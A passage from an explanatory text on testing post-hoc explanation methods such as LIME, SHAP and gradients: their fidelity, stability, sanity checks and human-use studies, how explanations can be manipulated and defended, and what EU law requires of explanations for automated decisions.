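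Narrowing the kernel also closes the gap. At a kernel width of 0.5, the surrogate for the film review gave 0.70, but its errors on the more distant copies grew. A small gap is therefore hard to interpret without the error on the other copies. The gap cannot be used to check a gradient, because the tangent always passes through the model's score at the input. Users can instead change the features by amounts they care about and compare the tangent's prediction with the model's new score. In the flu example, the tangent at 38 °C predicts a score of 1.00 for 39 °C, but the model gives 0.88.

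Even an excellent fit only shows that the surrogate imitates the model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions over the whole dataset. These are the R² values:

| Comparison | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Surrogate with the network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Network with the actual costs | 0.87 |
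| Ordinary linear regression with the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate with the actual costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate's predictions closely match the network's, but they are less accurate for actual costs than those of a linear regression trained directly on those costs. The 8% of the variation that the surrogate misses evidently includes much of what made the network more accurate.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity to the network, measured by R², was about 0.65 both in that range and among the top 10% of incomes. The surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network did in the middle range, but better in the top 10%. Checking fidelity would therefore not have revealed that the network had become unreliable. These surrogates cover a whole dataset instead of the neighbourhood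 of one input, but the same caution applies to LIME. A weight of +0.2 on headache describes the flu model, which may be wrong about flu.

### Stability

LIME draws its copies at random, so the same input can get a different explanation each time. Users can test this by running LIME at least ten times with different random seeds, comparing the lists of top features, and counting how often each weight changes sign. A common measure of how well the lists agree is the overlap used earlier to compare LIME with integrated gradients, which is 1 for identical lists.

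In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran this test on a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. They explained one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 copies and five features each time. Only three features appeared in every explanation. They also tested a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, which gives LIME 600 features to choose from. The table shows the average overlap between 20 runs for one tumour and two patients, including results for S-LIME, their stabilised version of LIME.

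| Length of the list | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Patient 1, LIME | Patient 1, S-LIME | Patient 2, LIME | Patient 2, S-LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

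For the tumour, the same two features always ranked highest, but their order often changed, which is a mild problem. The sepsis explanations would be useless to a doctor, because two runs for the same patient typically shared only one or two of their top five features.

The overlap expected by chance depends on the number of features. If an image has 40 patches, two random lists of 20 share about 10 of the roughly 30 patches that appear in either list, an overlap of about 0.33. With 72 patches, the figure is about 0.16. An overlap of 0.4 could therefore be close to chance for the first image and well above it for the second.

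Some of this instability comes from poor fit. When features interact, the surrogate's error on each copy acts like noise, and the weights depend on which copies LIME draws. For "not bad film", where the surrogate is off by 0.15 on every copy, the weight on "bad" averages −0.1 over many runs. With only 30 random copies per run, its standard deviation is about 0.05, so the weight is positive in roughly one run out of 30.

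Users should also rerun LIME with the kernel width halved and doubled, because repeating it with new seeds does not test the width. Changing the width can reverse a coefficient's sign even when sampling noise is negligible, as it did in the German credit example. If the sign depends on the width, the user has to decide which scale matters, because more perturbed copies will not resolve the disagreement.

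Gradients involve no random sampling, so they give the same result every time. The equivalent test is to change the input slightly and see how much the explanation changes. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) use a measure that also works for LIME, the largest ratio of change in the weights to change in the features among nearby inputs. A high ratio can mean that the explanation is fragile, but it can also mean that the model behaves differently a short distance away, in which case a stable explanation would be wrong.

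### Repairs for unstable explanations

The simplest fix is to draw more copies, but it is hard to know how many. The mathematical guarantees call for far too many to be useful. Garreau and Mardaoui proved a bound that grows with d⁷·e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of patches and ν is the kernel width. For 72 patches and a width of 0.25, that product is more than 10⁴⁰.

S-LIME works out the number of copies as it goes. LIME's Lasso stage adds features one at a time, each time choosing the feature most strongly correlated with the error that remains. Before S-LIME accepts a choice, it tests whether the leading feature would probably still be ahead of the runner-up in a fresh sample:

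1. Calculate the lead, and divide it by the standard deviation that the lead would have between two independent samples. Call the result t.
2. If t is at least 1.64 (for a 95% confidence level), accept the feature and go on to the next one.
3. Otherwise, increase the number of copies by a factor of (1.64/t)² and start again.

S-LIME needs about 2.7 times as many copies when t is 1 and about 270 times as many when t is 0.1. It would never stop if two features were equally important, so users have to set a maximum number of copies. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the sepsis patients, compared with LIME's 1,000. Much of the improvement in the table may therefore come from the extra copies. For the tumour, the remaining disagreement was between two features with almost equal effects. In such a case, reporting a tie would be more honest than sampling until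 one ranks higher.

BayesLIME, developed by Slack and colleagues, keeps LIME's weights and adds an interval to each one. (BayLIME, listed earlier, is a different method.) It treats the surrogate's errors as random noise, with a larger variance for copies further from the input, and calculates how uncertain this noise makes each weight. Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 copies and checked whether they contained the weights computed from 10,000 copies. Across thirteen sets of tabular rows and images, the intervals contained those weights between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time.

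BayesLIME can also estimate how many copies a user needs. If each feature is present in half the copies, then for 95% intervals of ±W the total is about

n = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/1.96)²)

where s² is the surrogate's weighted average squared error and π̄ is the average kernel weight. For the film review with equal weights, s² is 0.0225 and π̄ is 1. An interval of ±0.05 takes about 140 copies, and ±0.01 takes about 3,500. On images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 copies at the stricter levels of certainty, which suggests that a fixed default is too low for some inputs and wasteful for others.

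These intervals cover only sampling randomness. For exclusive-or, BayesLIME would give both features a misleading weight of zero, with an interval that shrinks as the number of copies grows. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares LIME's difficulties with highly non-linear models. They also report that explanations became 53% more stable on average. This figure combines BayesLIME with a similar version of SHAP, and it measures the effect of small changes to the input, not of new seeds.

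A third approach changes how LIME draws its copies. In one example in *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), two LIME explanations of the same photograph had an overlap of only 0.38, even with 16,384 copies each. Across 100 photographs, the overlap between top-20 lists was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000 copies.

Tan and colleagues trace this to the kernel and the ridge penalty. In their formula, the squared distance is the number of missing patches. With a kernel width of 0.25, a copy that lacks one patch gets a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth, and a copy that lacks 10 of 20 patches gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. Since nearly all copies lack many patches, their errors hardly count in the fit, and the penalty pulls all the feature weights towards zero. The order of the features then depends mostly on noise. Such a fit might also settle very slowly, since a bound in the appendix of *GLIME* requires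 a number of copies that grows with 2⁴ᵈ, where d is the number of patches. For 20 patches, 2⁴ᵈ is about 10²⁴.

Tan and colleagues call 0.25 the default width, but the package uses that width with the cosine distance, which gives a copy that lacks one of 20 patches a weight of 0.99. If the experiments used the formula as written, the result is a warning about one combination of settings, which users can create by accident if they change the distance but not the width.

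One version of GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling, so that it draws copies close to the input more often and weights all copies equally. In theory it approaches the same explanation as LIME, and in the experiments it was stable with only 200 to 400 copies. This result is also hard to interpret at a width of 0.25, because the formula implies that a patch is removed only about once in nine million draws. Nearly every set of 400 copies would then consist entirely of the original photograph, so repeated runs would give the same explanation regardless of the model. The comparison is more meaningful at a width of 1, where about 27% of the patches are missing, and this version still needed fewer copies than LIME.

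Another repair, DLIME, removes the randomness by replacing LIME's randomly altered copies of the input with real rows from the training data, so every run gives the same explanation. Zhou and colleagues note that it needs access to the training data and may find too few rows close to the input. The explanation would then be poor even though it is the same on every run, so users should check the fit again after any repair for instability.

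### Dependence on the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to propose two tests for image networks. The first replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and compares the new saliency maps with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, so it can only memorise the training images, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. A method fails a test if its maps stay nearly the same.

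The three-pixel network from the section on gradients shows how the first test works. Its cat score was 2h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃, and its saliency map was (3, 1, 4). If we replace the output weights 2, 1 and 5 with −1, 3 and 2, the map becomes (2, 4, 2). The darkest pixel in the map is now the brightest, so the gradient passes the test. An edge detector, which compares the brightness of neighbouring pixels, would give the same picture for both networks, so it would fail.

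Gradient × input changes from (6, −1, 0) to (4, 4, 0). The third value is zero both times because that pixel is black. In a full photograph, multiplying by the input can preserve enough of the picture that the two maps look alike even though their values differ.

Adebayo and colleagues found that plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions using one of the network's later layers, responded to the changes. Guided backpropagation, which also blocks negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly responded. Its maps are sharp and often outline the object, so they look more convincing than plain gradients. Maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients also still resembled the original image, even when their values had changed.

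Researchers later questioned how much the tests prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result depends on the task as well as the method. If a single object is the only informative part of every image, maps from quite different networks may reasonably highlight the same place. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact, so some features of the image still produce strong signals and a correct explanation may highlight them. They also showed that the test favours noisy maps, because noise makes two maps look different.

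Failing the test is therefore a good reason to investigate a method, especially if its maps barely change when the whole network is randomized. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the parameters in some way. LIME passes almost automatically because it fits its weights to the model's outputs. It could fail if the ridge penalty dominated the fit, because all the weights would then be close to zero for any model.

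### Removing the important features

If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top ones should change the score more than removing others. The usual test removes features in order of rank, records the score after each step, and compares the results with those from removing features in random order. An explanation fails if it does no better than the random order. Removing the bottom features should hardly change the score, which is worth checking too.

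This test can reject a correct explanation. For the saturated function from the section on gradients, removing one feature from (1, 1) has no effect, whichever feature the explanation ranks first. The test can also accept an incorrect explanation when features interact. With an AND of two features, removing either one reduces the score to zero, so an explanation that gives all the credit to one feature passes, and so does one that divides it equally.

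The choice of baseline also affects the result. If LIME fits its weights to photographs with grey patches, a test that greys out patches will favour LIME over a method that never used them. A photograph full of grey patches is also unlike the data the model was trained on, so the score may fall for that reason even if the patches hide nothing important. Basu and Chakraborty's best result held up when they filled the gaps with text from other examples, but this may not hold for other models.

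Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) dealt with off-data inputs by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The altered images are not off-data for the new network because it was trained on images like them. If the explanation is good, the removed pixels contained information needed for the task, so accuracy should fall sharply.

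Random removal did surprisingly little damage. With 90% of the pixels chosen at random and replaced, a retrained network still classified about 64% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 77% for intact images. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than random removal did. Two other methods lowered accuracy more, one by averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the image and the other by measuring the variance of the gradients across such copies.

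However, ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. Suppose a table contains temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the model uses only the Celsius column. A correct explanation ranks that column first, but after it is removed, the retrained model uses the Fahrenheit column and loses no accuracy. The explanation therefore fails the test, although it was right about the original model. Retraining also takes too much computation for most users, who want to check a single prediction. They can instead remove features without retraining, try several baselines, and look for a result that holds for all of them.

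### Agreement between methods

Another common check is to run a second method and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients. Their measures of agreement include the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and stricter versions that also require the same signs or the same order. The explanations often differed, more so for neural networks than for simpler models.

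They also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often ran into such disagreements at work. Few had a principled way of resolving them, and many relied on rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method or the explanation that best matched their intuition. Choosing explanations that match intuition is risky, because an explanation is most valuable when it reveals that the model does something unexpected.

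Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Integrated gradients and LIME divided the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently, and each result was correct under that method's definition. So the first step is to check whether the two methods use the same baseline and the same neighbourhood. If they do, any remaining difference often points to an interaction, which users can test directly by scoring the four combinations of two suspect features and calculating the mixed difference.

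Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because methods that approximate the model in similar ways miss the same things. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients agreed perfectly on x₁x₂ and (x₁² + x₂²)/2 at (1, 1), but a reader could not tell from any of their weights that only x₁x₂ contains an interaction.

### Use by people

Explanations are for people, so the most direct test is whether people do a task better with them than without. Ratings are easier to collect but can be misleading. Tan and colleagues asked ten people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition. LIME averaged 2.96 and GLIME 3.37, but an outline of the object in each photograph might also have scored well. Another group of ten rated how much explanations of incorrect predictions helped them understand the mistake, and LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42. The study did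 not test whether they had understood the mistakes correctly.

In a task with an objective answer, Slack and colleagues hid the parts of handwritten digits that an explanation marked as most important and asked 31 people to identify the digits. People made mistakes on 30.7% of the images with BayesLIME's choices hidden and on 25.7% with LIME's, so BayesLIME had found parts that were somewhat more informative to people. But people and networks may recognise a digit by different strokes. If a network relied on a stray mark in the corner, a correct explanation would do badly in this test.

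Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Students first predicted the model's outputs for a set of inputs, then studied other inputs with explanations, then predicted again. They did not see explanations for the inputs they were tested on, since these could have given away the answers. In a related test, they saw an explanation for one input and predicted the model's output for an altered version of that input. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on film reviews and on a table of personal data. LIME improved predictions by about 11 percentage points on the table but did not clearly improve them on the reviews. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

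Barlaug's test in the previous section also had an objective answer. It showed that LIME is weak on non-matching records, a problem that could easily have gone unnoticed in ratings.

Finding an unknown fault is even harder, unless it is as easy to see as the snow in the husky study. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) trained image networks to rely on planted signals, such as a small text tag, a stripe or a slight blur of the background. When people knew which signal to look for and it was visible, some explanations helped them confirm that the network used it. When they did not know, the explanations were much less useful, especially for the blur, which has no distinct location to highlight. Some methods also gave false alarms, highlighting the planted signal in networks that did not rely on it.

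These studies suggest a practical way to test explanations on one's own users. Participants judge some models with a known fault and some without it, but are not told what the fault is. A comparison group sees the same inputs and predictions without explanations. The tester then measures how often each group correctly accepts or rejects a model.

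## Manipulated explanations and the defences against them

The tests in the previous section mostly catch accidental faults, such as a poor fit or too few copies. Someone can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. For example, a bank that refuses a loan may prefer to give a reason that the applicant can't contest. Which defence works depends on whether the interested party controls the input, the model, or the settings of the explanation method.

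### What the interested party controls

Someone who controls only the input can still manipulate its explanation. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) found that barely visible changes to a photograph could drastically alter its explanation while leaving the network's output almost unchanged. This held for six explanation methods, including plain and integrated gradients, and for four network architectures. A doctor relying on such an explanation would have no reason to suspect that the image had been altered.

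A developer who controls the model can influence every explanation of it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that both methods can give innocuous explanations of a discriminatory model. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews similar findings that the owner of a neural network can change its explanations with little effect on its predictions.

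Whoever runs the explanation method can manipulate an explanation just by choosing the settings. In the German credit example, halving LIME's kernel width reversed the sign of a fifth of the weights, so a provider could report whichever version suited it better. This kind of manipulation is the hardest to prove because every number would be correct for its setting.

We can't expect readers to notice that an explanation has been manipulated. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which 140 crowd workers judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them.

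### Two models that agree on every case

Explanations can be manipulated partly because they depend on model behaviour that ordinary use never tests. Suppose two columns of a table, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every row. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ then give the same score for every row, so no test on real cases can distinguish them, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

LIME has the same problem. To explain the row (1, 1) with a replacement value of 0, it also scores the copies (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first model outputs 1 and 0 for these copies, and the second outputs 0 and 1. The two explanations differ only because of these rows, which never occur.

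*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) states the general result. Real data often lie on a surface within the space of all possible inputs, as the rows here lie on the line x₁ = x₂. A function with fixed values on that surface can be extended to the rest of the space with any derivatives perpendicular to the surface. The section on gradients showed that softmax leaves a similar freedom in class scores, which is removed by explaining probabilities instead. That does not help here, because the probabilities themselves can differ away from the data.

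Whether this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. If x₁ is a forbidden attribute and x₂ is a permitted one that always matches it, both models give every current applicant the same score. Their scores differ only for an applicant whose x₁ and x₂ values differ. In real tables the match is usually imperfect, so an auditor can look for such applicants and compare their scores.

### How quickly a gradient can turn

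The other reason is that a gradient can change direction over a short distance even if the score doesn't change at all. Take the distance from the origin as the score:

f(x₁, x₂) = √(x₁² + x₂²)

The inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) both score 0.1 and are only 0.14 apart. But the gradient is (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second, so the first explanation includes only feature 1 and the second only feature 2. Ten units from the origin, a step of the same length around the circle would hardly turn the gradient, because a large circle curves much less than a small one.

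Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let p and p₀ be two nearby inputs with the same score, and let n be the gradient scaled to length 1. Then

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

Here d is the length of the shortest constant-score path between the two inputs, and λ_max is the largest curvature of that constant-score surface nearby. For the small circle, the curvature is 1/0.1 = 10 and the path is 0.157 long, so the gradient can change by at most 1.57. It actually changes by 1.41.

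The second inequality applies to networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

softplus(a) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βa))

A larger β makes the corner sharper. C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The proof also requires that the gradient doesn't shrink to zero nearby.

An ordinary ReLU network has sharp corners where the curvature is unlimited, so the bound doesn't limit how much its explanations can change. Because d is measured along the surface, it may be large even between two photographs that look almost identical. The bound is an upper limit on the change, so an explanation may change little even when the bound is high.

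### Smoothing the network

The bound shrinks with β, which suggests a simple defence. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the original network for predictions but calculate the explanation on a copy that replaces every ReLU with softplus. A β of about 1 worked well. For all six methods, lowering β recovered the maps that the photographs had before they were altered.

SmoothGrad gave comparable protection but took much more computation. For a network with a single layer, the two defences are mathematically equivalent if the noise has a suitable distribution. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the maps look similar. In their experiments, manipulating the smoothed explanation directly was considerably harder, but still possible for someone who knew about the smoothing.

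Smoothing also changes explanations that nobody has manipulated. The three-pixel network from the section on gradients had the gradient (3, −1, 4). With softplus and β = 1, the gradient becomes (2.34, 0.01, 3.52). Pixel 2 nearly vanishes from the map because the third hidden unit, which is off in the original network, contributes in the smoothed copy. Brightening pixel 2 still lowers the original network's score.

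Developers can instead train the network itself to be smoother, for example by penalising gradients that change quickly. Baniecki and Biecek describe several such methods, one of which also made the predictions harder to manipulate. These methods require extra computation during training. Newer methods can certify that no change to the input within a set limit produces a misleading explanation. All these defences can help a developer protect sound explanations from outsiders, but they don't prevent the developer from manipulating the explanations.

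Another option is to average the maps from several explanation methods. The average stays close to the original when a manipulation targets only one method. It is less clear whether this holds when the manipulation targets the average itself.

### Perturbing within the data

If the problem comes from inputs that never occur, LIME could avoid sampling them. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) train a generative network on the tabular data to produce plausible rows similar to the one being explained. A second network discards the rows that still look artificial.

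They tested this on models that based their decisions entirely on one sensitive feature but had been altered so that their LIME explanations looked innocuous. The feature was race in the COMPAS data on reoffending, gender in the German credit data, and the white share of the population in data on crime in US communities. The table shows how often the sensitive feature appeared among the top features of an explanation. The last column gives the results when the attacker had full access to the defence.

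| Data and length of the list | LIME | Realistic copies | Realistic copies, defence known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, top 1 of 9 | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| COMPAS, top 3 of 9 | 42.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| German credit, top 1 of 9 | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| German credit, top 5 of 9 | 65.6% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| Communities, top 1 of 100 | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Communities, top 10 of 100 | 9.2% | 84.0% | 83.2% |

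The defence nearly solves the problem for COMPAS. It helps much less for the German credit data, where the top-five figures are not far above the 56% expected from a random list. In the communities data, the feature usually ranks in the top ten but almost never first, so a user who reads only the first line or two would still miss it.

Even realistic copies can't always show an auditor which column the model uses. If x₁ = x₂ in every copy, any two weights that add up to 1 fit both f = x₁ and f = x₂ perfectly. Because of its ridge penalty, LIME would then give each column a weight of about 0.5. Those weights are a fair description of how the score varies in real data, but they would be the same for either model.

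Baniecki and Biecek list other defences of this type. One lets users rule out impossible combinations of values before LIME draws its copies. A large difference between the explanations with and without these constraints is a warning sign. Another defence removes copies that look abnormal compared with their nearest neighbours in the real data. The examiner needs trustworthy data for any of these methods, so the data shouldn't come only from the company being examined.

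### Combining LIME and SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP value because they reason that the two methods fail under different conditions. LIME stays accurate longer but then fails abruptly, whereas SHAP weakens earlier and more gradually. In tests on COMPAS, the product stayed accurate over a wider range of conditions and then declined gradually.

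The evidence for multiplying LIME and SHAP values is thin, because Chauhan and colleagues tested the product only on models designed to mislead LIME or SHAP. They acknowledge that a fair comparison would need models designed to mislead the combination. They also did not check whether the product explains ordinary models well. It may not, because two negative values multiply to a positive one, and the product is zero whenever either method gives a feature zero. If a manipulation has pushed the sensitive feature's LIME weight to zero, the product is therefore zero even when the SHAP value is correct.

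### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

The most general criticism comes from Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They accept that methods like LIME are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model. But a bank and an applicant it has rejected have conflicting interests. The applicant might use the explanation to show discrimination, so the bank has an incentive to provide one that nobody can contest.

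Their argument does not require the bank to lie. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, they say, only different ways of summarising its behaviour. The bank therefore has four choices that affect the explanation, and it can defend almost any of them:

- **The method.** Four methods gave clearly different explanations of one person's prediction by the same model.
- **The method's settings.** LIME's kernel width is one of them.
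- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- **The reference data.** In a constructed example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of only their own group moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

Counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed the decision, leave just as much choice about which explanation to give. With a typical model of the German credit data, each applicant had more than 100 counterfactuals.

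An outside examiner would need to query the model to check whether the explanations match it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner chooses. Even access to the source code would not reveal whether the bank had picked the correct explanation, because there is no correct one to compare it with. They add that researchers still don't know which legally relevant properties an examiner can establish through queries. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave the bank this much discretion has to forbid such models and require simpler ones.

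Much of the bank's freedom to choose an explanation exists because nobody has specified what the explanation should measure. Gradients, LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they can be expected to disagree. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the bank chooses what to measure. That is true today, but a regulator could specify the method, its settings and the reference data in advance. The bank would still choose the model, and the x₁ = x₂ example shows how much that choice can affect the explanation.

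The advice to query the model directly is also of little use to the applicant, who sees one decision and one explanation. Baniecki and Biecek describe experiments in which users of a remote service would have needed impractically many queries to discover that its explanations were false. The applicant therefore needs an examiner or some other guarantee that the bank's explanation is reliable.

### Proving that the explanation was computed correctly

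In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer a cryptographic guarantee in direct response to Bordt and colleagues. A customer normally can't rule out that the bank explained a different model from the one that made the decision, or that it did not run LIME as it claims. The guarantee addresses both suspicions.

The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the model's parameters but prevents the bank from changing them later. The bank can commit to LIME's settings in the same way or make them public. Each customer then receives a prediction, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without disclosing the parameters, that the bank carried out a stated calculation on the committed model.

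LIME's random copies are a weak point because a bank could rerun the method until it liked the result. In ExpProof, the bank commits to one random number, the customer supplies another, and their sum determines the copies. To save computation, the proof shows only that the error of the reported weights is within a small margin of the lowest possible, rather than repeating the fitting of the surrogate.

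Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three tables with 14 to 23 columns, using 300 copies per explanation and networks with two layers of 16 hidden units. The bank needed at most about a minute and a half to generate a proof, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. They also tried a version that first finds the nearest input with the opposite decision and explains the model there, which helps when all the copies around the applicant would be refused. This version took almost five minutes per proof. Modern networks are far larger, so we can infer little from these times about how long the proofs would take for them.

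The guarantee also doesn't protect against a model that somebody has trained to look innocuous. Such a model still passes, because the bank commits to it and explains it correctly. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would take a proof of how the bank trained the model, which they leave to other work. A proof also doesn't make an explanation informative. For example, ExpProof could certify the misleading zero weights that an equal-weight fit gives for an exclusive-or. It does stop the bank from choosing a different model or kernel width for each customer.

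### What EU law requires

Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no general right to an explanation and that the EU's highest court would have to settle the details. The court has since settled some of them in a case described in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

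In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the specific automated decision about them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every computational step is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. That could put the regulator in the position of Bordt and colleagues' examiner, although its right to see the information may not include a right to query the model.

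The Court also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A list of LIME weights doesn't give this information directly. Suppose an applicant scores 0.45, the cut-off is 0.50, and the gradient is 0.01 per thousand euros of income. A linear estimate is that another 5,000 euros would have been enough, but the bank has to run the model with the higher income to find out. It can then give the applicant a statement that is either true or false, which a weight is not.

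This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, in December 2023, the Court held that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if it plays a determining role in whether the lender grants credit.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further for loans. From 20 November 2026, its Article 18(8) lets consumers ask for a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves any automated processing. The explanation must cover the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also ask for human intervention and a review.

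Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

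artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026. But the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it does list the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The right therefore seems to be formally in force already, but it may be difficult to use before then.

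None of these provisions, as described here, mentions LIME, SHAP or gradients, or specifies how accurate an explanation must be. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, criticise the AI Act for offering individuals little beyond an explanation and a complaint that the authorities need not answer. They point to equality law as a stronger model in one respect, since once an applicant establishes a preliminary case of discrimination, the other side must prove that none took place. A comparison of the model's decisions for different groups is likely to be better evidence for that preliminary case than the weights in one person's explanation.
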